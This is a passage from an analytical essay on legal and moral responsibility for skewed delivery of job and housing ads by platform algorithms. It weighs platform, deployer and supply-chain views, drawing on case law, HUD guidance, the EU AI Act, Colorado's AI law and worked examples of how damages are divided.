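The defenders' best reply is that any way of allocating slots favours someone. If the warehouse employer gets more views from women, a shop gets fewer or pays more for them. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge a trade-off between reducing apparent bias and allocating resources efficiently. This is a good reason not to accuse the platform of prejudice, but a weaker one for leaving the skew alone, particularly since the platform has had public notice of the problem since the study appeared in 2019.

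### Predictions from linked traits

Meta calls its tools content-neutral, meaning that they treat ads alike whatever the ads contain. A tool can do that and still treat people differently. The scam case concerned ads that were allegedly unlawful in themselves, whereas the warehouse ad is lawful and the dispute is over who sees it. Goldman, who is otherwise sympathetic to platforms, writes that "tools are never neutral". Courts have also disagreed about neutrality. In a case about college ads, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let a claim based on delivery alone go forward.

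A model that applies one formula to everyone, without data on sex, can still score women lower on average because of the pages they follow. Defenders of the platform can fairly say that nearly every interest is linked to sex or race to some degree, so a ban on using linked interests would leave little to predict with. Detailed data can also help people who differ from their group. A woman who follows forklift-training pages may get a high score, while a cruder model would score her as an average woman.

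That helps women whose online history resembles that of the men who clicked, but not a woman who would take the job and has never shown an interest in warehouses online. Brody's objection from the railway cases applies to her. A formula designed without any intent to exclude women can therefore still treat them unequally. Defenders reply that an unintended disparity should not count as discrimination, and the US government's retreat from disparate impact has strengthened their position.

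### Jobs, homes and shoes

Tucker told a reporter that the price effect would apply to housing, insurance, shoes and banking jobs alike, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. But missing a job ad can have worse consequences than missing a shoe ad, because people already know that shops sell shoes but may never learn that an employer was hiring. Lambrecht and Tucker worry that women who don't see information about STEM careers may never apply for STEM jobs.

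A defender might answer that people who aren't shown an ad can still find work through job boards, friends and employers' own sites. That is usually true for a single ad, and the loss may be trivial. But the STEM ad was meant partly for people who weren't already looking, and if most job ads are skewed in the same direction, the losses add up.

The difference in stakes also suggests a limit on liability. Goldman accepts that special rules on discriminatory advertising already cover jobs, housing and financial services. A duty to correct delivery in those categories would not affect ads for the prayer group or the orthopaedic shoes. Advertisers already have to declare ads in those categories, so the platform wouldn't need to inspect every campaign for a hidden motive.

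Goldman's alarm about the California ruling was still reasonable, because the judges' reasoning could apply to gender-based or age-based ads for almost any product, not just insurance. A narrower rule would leave disputes about which products and services it should cover. Insurance, college places and health care all matter more than shoes, and Goldman was unsure whether the existing restrictions covered insurance.

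## The view that the deployer stays responsible for the result

If a platform is only a tool, whoever used it is the obvious party to hold responsible. Supporters of deployer responsibility go further and say the employer remains responsible even if the platform is far from neutral. They argue that the employer owed job-seekers equal treatment before it bought any ad, and that buying one doesn't end that duty. A company that hires a recruiter can't ignore how the recruiter treats women, and on this view the same is true when it uses an ad platform.

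Another argument for this view concerns incentives. If handing a task to software ended the duty, an employer who automated its recruiting and asked no questions would be safer than one who carefully did the work itself.

US officials have applied this view to landlords. According to Planetizen's *HUD Issues Fair Housing Guidance for AI* (2024), the housing department told landlords who screen tenants that they would be accountable for discrimination by other firms' algorithms. Job ads are a harder case because a landlord receives the screening result and acts on it, whereas the warehouse employer never learns which women the platform didn't show the ad to.

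### Agents and non-delegable duties

Two legal doctrines can make someone answer for another party's conduct. The more familiar is liability for agents, which makes an employer or other principal answer for what its agents do in the course of their work. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), an interracial couple alleged that a salesman at a California estate agency had stopped them from buying a house because of their race. The US Supreme Court said that the Fair Housing Act follows this rule, so the agency could be liable for the salesman's conduct even if it was not at fault itself.

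An agent acts on someone's behalf and subject to that person's control. Facebook places the warehouse ad on the employer's behalf, but the employer can't direct how Facebook scores each viewer. That makes Facebook look more like an independent contractor, and clients are usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs.

A non-delegable duty is an exception to that rule. Someone who owes such a duty can pay a contractor to do the work but remains liable if the contractor does it badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver hit another car when her brakes failed. A mechanic had recently overhauled them, and she had no reason to suspect a fault. The California Supreme Court held her liable because hiring a mechanic did not relieve her of the duty to keep her brakes in working order.

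If employers owed a duty of this kind to job-seekers, the warehouse employer would be responsible for its 75% male audience even if it couldn't have known about it. But courts don't readily find such duties in civil rights statutes. In *Meyer*, the Supreme Court found nothing in the Fair Housing Act to support the lower court's holding that the estate agency's owner personally had a non-delegable duty to prevent discrimination. Claims against advertisers therefore usually rest on what they did themselves.

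### What the statutes cover

Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids an employer to publish, or "cause" someone else to publish, a job ad that indicates a preference based on sex or race. Teachout (2019), in *EEOC Says Facebook Job Ads by Seven Companies Discriminated*, notes that the federal law on age discrimination has a similar ban. The Fair Housing Act has one for housing ads. Because these statutes cover anyone who causes the publication, an employer is still responsible when a newspaper or website prints the ad.

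However, the ad has to indicate a preference. HUD's (2024) guidance on digital advertising explains that courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand a housing ad, regardless of what the advertiser intended. An ordinary reader of the warehouse ad sees a job open to everyone and can't tell that three quarters of the other readers are men. These provisions are therefore much better suited to ads with a discriminatory message than to ads shown to a skewed audience.

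Other parts of Title VII concern how an employer recruits. A worker can challenge a "particular employment practice" that an employer "uses" and that has a disparate impact. Courts have had to decide whether this covers recruiting by word of mouth, which also leaves others to determine who hears about a job. In *Barnett v. W. T. Grant* (1975), a federal appeal court ruled against a company that found its long-distance truck drivers, all of them white, largely by word of mouth. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991), another appeal court ruled for an employer that had waited for its workers to tell their friends. The court reasoned that passive reliance on word of mouth was not the employer's practice.

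The warehouse employer is less passive than that, because it picked the platform, asked for clicks and paid for the result. There is therefore a reasonable argument that it "uses" Facebook's delivery as a recruiting practice. Whether the resulting disparity would be unlawful is a separate question.

### An advertiser that excludes a group

The case for holding the deployer responsible is strongest when the deployer used the platform's settings to exclude people. In July 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven employers had broken the law with their Facebook job ads. In letters to Capital One and Enterprise, the EEOC said that each company had limited the age of people who could view its ads, according to Claims Journal (2019).

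The EEOC found that Capital One, Enterprise Holdings, Edward Jones and DriveTime had discriminated by age only, and that Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing had discriminated by both age and sex. These were the first results from 66 charges that the Communications Workers of America union and individual workers had filed against employers, according to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*. All 66 alleged age bias, and ten also alleged sex bias.

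A finding of reasonable cause is an invitation to settle, not a judgment, and the dispute may go to court if the parties can't agree. ProPublica's *Employers Used Facebook to Keep Women and Older Workers From Seeing Job* reported that Edward Jones strongly denied discriminating. The ads dated from 2018 or earlier, before Facebook removed the age and sex settings for job ads. The findings therefore don't cover delivery, but they show that the agency held employers responsible for choices they made with tools Facebook supplied.

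Private plaintiffs have had more trouble. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ad Bias Claims Would Be Tough to Prove, Lawyers Say* (2019) said employers would have the upper hand in court. The Communications Workers of America had already sued T-Mobile, Amazon and Cox, along with a class of hundreds of employers that its *Class Action Complaint* (2017) accused of keeping job ads from older workers. In March 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Amazon and T-Mobile as too "vague and conclusory" to show that the plaintiffs had personally suffered discrimination. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, T-Mobile Defeat Claims Based On Age-Targeted Ads*, she also allowed the plaintiffs to try again and ordered the companies to give them more information.

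A federal appeal court dealt with the same problem in 2025. Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., was looking for a flat to rent. Several property companies had limited their Facebook ads to people aged 50 or under, and she sued them under local discrimination and consumer laws. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete, personal injury that the defendant's conduct caused.

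In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), Judge Rushing wrote for a unanimous court that Opiotennione had no standing to sue. Millions of people had not seen the ads, including many younger people the companies had targeted. Opiotennione argued that she was injured by losing an equal chance to receive the ads, but the court held that this injury was not personal enough because everyone over 50 could claim it. She had not asked the companies for anything or searched for their flats, and their websites gave the details to anyone who looked. The court distinguished her case from that of Vargas, who had run the same housing search as a white friend and allegedly seen fewer ads.

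The court also thought it speculative that she would have seen the ads without the age limit, because Facebook's software would still have decided who saw them. The companies had openly excluded people her age, yet this uncertainty helped them avoid the claim. A woman suing the warehouse employer would face the same difficulty and would have no such exclusion to point to.

The court didn't decide whether age-targeted housing ads are lawful. State courts can set their own rules on standing, and a government agency doesn't have to show that it missed an ad. But if enforcement depends mainly on private suits in federal court, the deployer may have a duty that no one can enforce.

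### An advertiser that chooses the pictures

Employers advertising jobs on Facebook can no longer exclude women by ticking a box, but they still choose the photographs in their ads. In *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023) argue that choosing pictures of only one sex is almost the same as targeting that sex. A picture can influence both who sees an ad and who applies.

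In January 2023 they collected current ads for truck drivers and nurses from Facebook's Ad Library. They chose these jobs because truck drivers are overwhelmingly male and nurses overwhelmingly female. Two people labelled the apparent sex of the workers in each distinct image, ignoring patients and drivers' families. The researchers dropped advertisers whose images they couldn't classify reliably. Of the rest, 159 truck-driver advertisers and 259 nurse advertisers had at least one image with a person in it.

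| | Truck-driver advertisers | Nurse advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Showed only the stereotypical sex | 90 of 159 (57%) | 108 of 259 (42%) |
| The same, among those with a single image | 25 of 33 (76%) | 45 of 64 (70%) |
| The same, among those with 15 or more images | 4 of 29 (14%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| That sex's share of the US workforce in the job | 91.9% men | 87.9% women |

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova call this a prevalent form of discrimination, but the last row of the table makes that conclusion less certain. An advertiser who needed one photograph and picked a US truck driver at random would show a man about 92% of the time, whereas only 76% of the single-image advertisers did. The researchers also examined advertisers who had many images and had probably thought about them. Among their images with people, men appeared in 83% of those for truck drivers and women in 71% of those for nurses,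 so advertisers for both jobs showed the less common sex more often than it occurs in the job.

But the pictures are heavily skewed compared with an even split. According to the study, someone has to choose between these baselines, and it is unclear whether the employer or the platform should.

The Ad Library doesn't report who saw job ads, so the study couldn't measure the effect of the pictures on delivery. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova estimated it from an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advertised a lumber job to equal numbers of Black and White users. The audience was 72% White when the picture showed a White man and 45% White when it showed a Black man.

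The study imagines an employer who runs 100 such ads, 51 showing White men and 49 showing Black men:

**(51 × 72% + 49 × 45%) ÷ 100 = 58.77% White**

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova present this as a small imbalance in pictures that delivery amplifies into a large one. But according to a footnote, the audience would be 58.5% White even with 50 pictures of each, so the extra White man adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Nearly all of the skew would have occurred anyway. If the employer used only pictures of White men, the audience would be 72% White, 13.5 points more than with an even mix. The choice of pictures can therefore matter a great deal, but in this example it does so only when the choice is lopsided.

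An employer controls the pictures in its ads more fully than any other part of the process. In 2021 the job site Monster showed different people in ads for different jobs, and women made up only 28% of the people in its technician ads. By 2022 most of its ads used one image of a varied group, and women made up 67% of the people in the technician ads. Monster didn't need Facebook's data or permission to make the change.

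The legal basis for a claim is also firmer here. HUD's housing rules cover photographs that suggest a home is not available to a particular group. For jobs, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova point to a 2004 settlement in which the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch agreed to make the people in its marketing more diverse. They also note that Meta's Variance Reduction System corrects who sees an ad but not who responds to it. If the warehouse ad reaches men and women equally but shows only men, some women may still decide that the job isn't for them. The employer would be much more to blame for that than the platform.

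An employer could instead offset a skew by picturing women in ads for mostly male jobs, but just 5 of the 159 truck-driver advertisers showed only women. The law is also unsettled on whether an employer may favour one group in its pictures to widen its recruitment.

### An advertiser that is neutral throughout

The warehouse employer excluded nobody. Suppose its ad also shows no people. The closest appellate ruling, from California, concerns a university whose alleged conduct was not neutral.

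Vivek Shah, a 37-year-old man, sued Woodbury University, alleging that it and Facebook had chosen to show the university's Facebook ads only to women aged 18 to 24. The trial court found his complaint inadequate in January 2025 and gave him 20 days to amend it. He didn't, and in April a judge granted the university's motion to dismiss the case, according to *Tentative Ruling* (Nellon, 2025).

The California Court of Appeal ruled for the university in October 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads*, quotes the main steps of its reasoning. Shah, who had not sued Facebook, argued that Woodbury had aided and abetted Facebook in denying him full access to its services. Aiding and abetting requires substantial assistance or encouragement. But Shah had repeatedly alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm discriminated whatever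 audience an advertiser selected. By his own account, Woodbury had told Facebook "to do something Facebook would do anyway", and the court held that this could not count as substantial assistance. The earlier ruling in Liapes's case didn't change the result, because she had accused Facebook of helping advertisers, not the other way round.

If that reasoning protects an advertiser who allegedly asked for young women, it should also protect one who asked for all adults. It also means, uncomfortably, that the more consistently a platform discriminates, the harder it is to show that any advertiser contributed. If Woodbury did limit its ads to young women, that choice alone was enough to exclude Shah, whatever the algorithm did next. When either of two acts would have caused the same harm, courts often don't let either party escape liability by blaming the other.

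The warehouse employer couldn't rely completely on the ruling. Facebook would probably have skewed the audience somewhat whatever the employer did, but perhaps less if the employer had asked for views instead of clicks. The ruling also concerned only whether Woodbury had helped Facebook discriminate. An employer might still breach a duty of its own by recruiting through a channel it knows to be skewed.

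### What HUD asked of advertisers

HUD's guidance of April 2024 came closest to setting out such a duty, though only for housing, mortgages and related services. HUD recognised that delivery can exclude people without the advertiser's knowledge and against its wishes. In one example, a mortgage lender advertises to an entire metropolitan area to avoid neglecting minority areas. The delivery system predicts that people in wealthier, Whiter neighbourhoods are most likely to respond, and shows the ad only there. HUD said this might violate the Fair Housing Act even though the lender never intended it, but didn't say whether the lender or the platform would be liable.

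The guidance asked advertisers to do four things:

- use platforms that are working to reduce discriminatory delivery, and find out how they do it before buying ads
- identify housing ads to the platform as housing ads
- check the make-up of any customer list used to build an audience
- monitor the results of each campaign, "to the extent possible", and correct discriminatory ones.

Advertisers are fully able to check their customer lists. HUD imagined an estate agent who uploads the names of people who attended a recent viewing. If they were all White, an ad shown only to them will reach only White people, and a tool that finds similar users may extend the pattern to thousands more. Monitoring is harder, and the qualifier "to the extent possible" allows for the possibility that advertisers cannot see everything.

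HUD withdrew the guidance and seven other documents effective 17 September 2025, and announced this in April 2026 in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). HUD says its policy is to keep guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. In July, HUD announced the withdrawal of 13 more documents, according to *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026).

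Withdrawing the guidance has limited legal effect because it was never binding. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and people can still bring their own suits within two years. But NLIHC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, points out that housing providers had used the documents as benchmarks. Lenders no longer have official guidance on how much checking is enough.

### A duty to prevent what one cannot see

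The main objection to deployer responsibility is that people shouldn't have a duty to prevent something they can neither see nor control. The warehouse employer, for instance, gets no report on its audience's race and can't change the platform's predictions.

*Maloney v. Rath* shows that the law sometimes imposes liability anyway, since the driver couldn't see the fault in her brakes either. But she could choose her mechanic, insure against accidents and perhaps recover the money from the mechanic who had caused the failure. An employer that has to accept a large platform's standard terms may have no similar claim. The court also only had to award damages for a past collision, whereas an order to produce an even audience would require the warehouse employer to influence an auction that someone else runs.

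Strict liability could also be ruinous. California's Unruh Act, which covers sales to consumers but not hiring, sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation. If 10,000 women could each claim that amount for missing an insurance ad, the advertiser would owe $40 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Appeals Court to Vacate Order Treating Ordinary Age-Targeted Ads* (2026) warns of this danger in a case against Google, saying the order under appeal threatens every business in California. That case is about deliberate targeting by age, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* extends the worry to unintended skew, arguing that the Liapes ruling exposes advertisers as well as platforms to suits over incidental correlations.

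These objections are convincing against a duty to guarantee the result, but less so against a duty to take reasonable care. A 2016 HUD rule shows how such a duty might work. It made a landlord, for example, directly liable for failing to stop discrimination by a third party if the landlord knew or should have known about it and had the power to correct it.

The "should have known" standard is easier to meet than it was. Researchers published the first large studies of skewed ad delivery in 2019, and the Justice Department sued Meta over it in 2022. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova describe a legal charge that the group Real Women in Trucking brought against Meta, citing more than 75 job ads that had reached mostly men. Women made up only 5% of the audience for one employer's ad for truck drivers in North Carolina. A large trucking firm that advertises on Facebook can hardly say now that it had no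 reason to check who sees its ads.

An employer has some power to correct the result, though it is more limited. It can ask the platform what it does about skew in job ads and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. It can check the breakdown of its audience by sex and try a different objective if the result is lopsided. If that fails, it can move some of its spending to another platform, such as LinkedIn, where the 2021 audit of delivery-driver ads found no gender skew.

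The warehouse employer can add another channel and keep the Facebook ad, since dropping it would lose the 250 women who did see it. Suppose the employer also advertises in a local jobs newsletter whose 1,000 readers are 60% women. If nobody sees both ads, together they reach 1,150 men and 850 women, and the male share falls from 75% to 57.5%. The newsletter costs money, but the employer can use it without any of Facebook's data.

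Larger employers should do more than smaller ones. A national retailer that hires thousands of people a year can afford to test its ads and is important enough for a platform to answer its questions. A café looking for one cook probably can't do much more than label the ad correctly and glance at the audience report. If many large employers asked about skew, platforms would have a commercial reason to correct it, which they otherwise mostly lack.

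A duty of care works much less well for race. An employer that has asked, tested and advertised elsewhere may still have an ad that reaches few Black job-seekers, and Facebook's reports won't show this. The employer would still be liable under the strict version of this view. If it owed only reasonable care, it would have done enough, and the job-seekers who missed the ad would have no claim against it.

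## The view that responsibility should be divided along the supply chain

The employer, the platform, its users and rival advertisers all helped determine who saw the warehouse ad, so it is hard to hold only one of them responsible. Each can blame another and be partly right. If courts and regulators accept all these excuses, the women who missed the ad will have nobody to hold to account.

People who want to divide responsibility along the AI supply chain would hold each party responsible for its own part. This seems fair, but someone has to decide how large each part is and who bears the loss when a court can't make one of the parties pay.

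### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" among government officials. Responsibility in a complex organisation can spread across so many people that none of them seems accountable for the result, according to a summary by AIhub, a website about AI research.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She started from the ordinary view that people are to blame for a harm if they helped cause it and were at fault in doing so. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Programmers had made errors, designers had left out hardware safeguards found in earlier models, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that its machine was dangerous. No single mistake explained the accidents,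 so everyone involved had a plausible excuse. Nissenbaum thought this made blame harder to assign, but she didn't think it made anyone innocent.

She also described three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and argued that machine learning adds new difficulties. The warehouse ad shows one of them. A bug is a departure from what the programmer meant, but a model can underestimate women's interest in warehouse work without any faulty code. The platform can describe that mistake as ordinary statistical error.

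Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care for people who build software, so that anyone who fell below them would plainly be at fault. She also favoured strict liability, which would make software producers pay for harm even without proof of fault. She wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate. Two people who rob a bank together, for example, are each fully to blame, but the bank only needs its money back once. A court can therefore divide the damages for the warehouse ad between the platform and the employer without implying that either is only partly to blame.

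### The responsibility gap

In the many-hands problem, several people may be at fault but are hard to identify. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the more radical claim that sometimes no one is responsible. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have known what it would do and done something about it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that neither can then be morally responsible or liable. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

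The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the more modest point that as systems become more complex, it gets harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for what. This could be true even if someone is always responsible.

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. For instance, we can demand an explanation from a company or insist that it change its practices, even if nobody there foresaw the harm. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that any gap would result from human choices about who should answer for a technology, not from the technology itself. On this view, people who speak of a gap are describing an unwillingness to assign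 blame.

For the warehouse ad, the critics seem mostly right, at least about the platform. Facebook can predict that a model with these inputs, optimized for clicks, will skew the audiences of some job ads, because researchers have been publishing examples since 2019. It can't predict whether a particular woman will see the ad, but an insurer doesn't know which customers will crash either, and it is still expected to plan for crashes. Matthias's argument is stronger the first time a system does a new kind of thing. It might have excused an employer in 2015 who had never heard of delivery skew.

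Even then, strict liability could compensate the victims without anyone having to be at fault. It wouldn't satisfy people who want someone to blame, but they may have to accept that some harms are nobody's fault.

### Supply chains

Nissenbaum was mostly concerned with people inside organisations. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh shifted the focus to relationships between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the common premise of this work, that as AI systems become more modular, many actors share responsibility for building and running them.

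Suppose the warehouse employer hires a recruitment agency, which uses an ad-buying tool from another firm. That firm uses a third company's language model to write the ad, and the tool places it on Facebook. The employer deals only with the agency and may not know that the other firms exist. Cobbe and her co-authors call the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". They recommend looking at the whole chain, including the power a few large companies have over everyone else's terms, because an audit of any single firm could miss how the result came about.

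Researchers still know fairly little about what these chains look like in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* says that empirical work on the relationships between the organisations in them is underdeveloped. This makes it harder to divide responsibility by contribution, since a court can't assign a share to a firm that nobody has identified.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why companies in a supply chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons or may not realise that it has created one. The risk may also come from how two companies' products interact, so neither company would find it by testing only its own. The paper calls the result "accountability fragmentation" and proposes allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

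Those four criteria favour giving the platform the larger share of responsibility for the warehouse ad, because it has the data and controls the auction. The employer would bear more if it ignored a report showing a lopsided audience or pictured only men in the ad. The criteria can conflict, for example when a small ad-buying firm knows about a skew but has no power over it, and the paper doesn't weight them.

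Critics of a purely divided system worry that blame will fall on whoever is easiest to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a dispute over a job ad, that person could be the employer's recruiter, who clicked "publish" and whose name is on the account.

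### Dividing a loss of $100,000

The legal rules for dividing a loss matter much more than they might seem to. Suppose a court finds that the women who missed the warehouse ad lost a total of $100,000 in wages, and that the platform was 80% at fault and the employer, as deployer, was 20% at fault.

These percentages are a judgment about fault and can't simply measure causation. If the skew would have disappeared had either party acted differently, each caused all of it, and the causal shares would add up to 200%.

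Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The women collect $80,000 from the platform and $20,000 from the employer. Under joint and several liability, they may collect the whole $100,000 from either one. If they choose the employer, it pays them $100,000 and then recovers $80,000 from the platform through a claim called contribution. When everyone is solvent and can be sued, the two rules lead to the same final payments.

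Several liability differs from joint and several liability when one party can't be made to pay. Suppose the platform is immune, perhaps because of Section 230, and the employer can't recover anything from it either. Under several liability, the women get $20,000. Under joint and several liability, they get the full $100,000, all of it from an employer that was only 20% at fault. If the employer is bankrupt instead, joint and several liability makes the platform pay the employer's share as well as its own.

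| Situation | Rule | Women receive | Platform finally pays | Employer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | Several | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Both can pay | Joint and several | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Platform immune | Several | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Platform immune | Joint and several | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Employer bankrupt | Several | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
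| Employer bankrupt | Joint and several | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The $20,000 figure also depends on the court counting the immune platform's fault when it calculates the shares. If the court counts only the parties it can order to pay, the employer's share becomes 100%, and several liability gives the same result as joint and several liability.

Joint and several liability is harsh on the employer, but several liability shifts the hardship to the women, who did nothing wrong. Most people would probably prefer to burden a party that was partly at fault. That preference weakens as the party's share of the fault shrinks, and it is hard to defend making a café that was 1% at fault pay for everything.

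Immunity also affects who takes precautions. Suppose the platform could have prevented the whole loss for $30,000 and the employer could have done so for $60,000. If each is liable for its share, the platform will spend $30,000 to avoid paying $80,000. If the platform is immune, it has no legal reason to spend anything. Under several liability the employer won't act either, because it would spend $60,000 to avoid paying $20,000. Under joint and several liability the employer will act, so the women are protected, but at twice the necessary cost. This is again Calabresi's point about the cheapest cost avoider. Dividing responsibility works well when every party with a large share has to pay it.

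Under US law, an employer that loses a Title VII case over a job ad might be unable to recover any of the money from the platform, even if Section 230 didn't exist. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline had to give back pay to female cabin crew because of discriminatory wages it had negotiated with unions. The Supreme Court held that neither Title VII nor the Equal Pay Act gave the airline a right to make the unions contribute.

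### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also agree on who will bear a loss. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to reimburse the other for what it has to pay. If the platform's terms require the employer to indemnify it, the platform pays the women $80,000 and the employer reimburses it. The women still get their $100,000, since a contract between two companies can't take away a third person's claim, but the employer ends up paying all of it. In the example about precautions, the platform no longer has a reason to spend $30,000. If the platform instead indemnifies the employer, the platform bears the whole $100,000 and has even more reason to take precautions.

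When a large retailer negotiates with a software supplier, the two may well assign the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply and adjust the price to match. An economist might say that no fix is needed because sensible companies would reach such agreements themselves, but this is much less likely when a warehouse accepts a platform's standard terms with a click.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such arrangements. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a developer had settled claims that its apartment buildings were inaccessible to disabled people, and then tried to recover its costs from the architect. A federal appeal court refused, reasoning that an owner who could pass on the entire cost of breaking the Fair Housing Act or the Americans with Disabilities Act would have less reason to obey them. The ruling is awkward for anyone who favours divided responsibility,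 because the developer had to pay even though the architect may have made the mistake.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties before anyone has suffered a loss. Most fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work.

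The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any input data they control is suitable, and report serious problems.

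A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk. It also takes them on if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, as an employer might by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider then normally has to cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs. This is sensible because the duties move to the firm that made the important choice. The warehouse employer wouldn't become a provider merely by asking Facebook for clicks.

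The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for recruiting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Facebook's delivery system seems to fit, although Meta could argue that it built the system for ads in general. Meta's separate category for job ads would weaken that argument.

The deployer would be harder to identify. The employer starts the campaign, but Meta runs the system on its own servers and decides how it works, so Meta might be both provider and deployer. If regulators treated the employer as the deployer, they would be asking it to oversee auctions it can't observe.

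None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, which include job ads. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products such as machinery.

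The amendment does help deployers in one respect. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, on the ground that their actions can cause bias too. But an employer still has to get the data, and the permission doesn't oblige a platform to provide it.

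### Compensation in Europe

A company that breaks the AI Act's rules can face a large fine, but the Act doesn't give victims a right to damages. They have to rely on other laws, and the EU's newest liability law doesn't cover discrimination.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, victims can claim the full amount from any of them. This would be the $100,000 rule for the warehouse ad, if the directive applied.

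The directive almost certainly doesn't cover a woman who lost wages because she never saw an ad. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Its preamble says that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic losses don't by themselves trigger liability, and her loss is purely economic and results from alleged discrimination. She could still sue under national equality law, if a court accepts that the skew was unlawful.

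The European Commission had planned to make such claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. When it announced the proposal, the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a harm the directive would cover. But governments and the European Parliament made little progress on it. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

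That was a setback for dividing responsibility, because a victim who faces several companies, each with part of the evidence, has the most to gain from disclosure.

### Colorado's law

Colorado has come closest to writing divided responsibility into American law. Its first attempt, passed in 2024, required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement in April 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Both xAI and the department argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech.

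Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments and relies mainly on disclosure, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, training data and known limitations, although they may withhold trade secrets. This addresses some of the fragmentation that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes. Deployers must tell people when an automated tool contributes to an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days.

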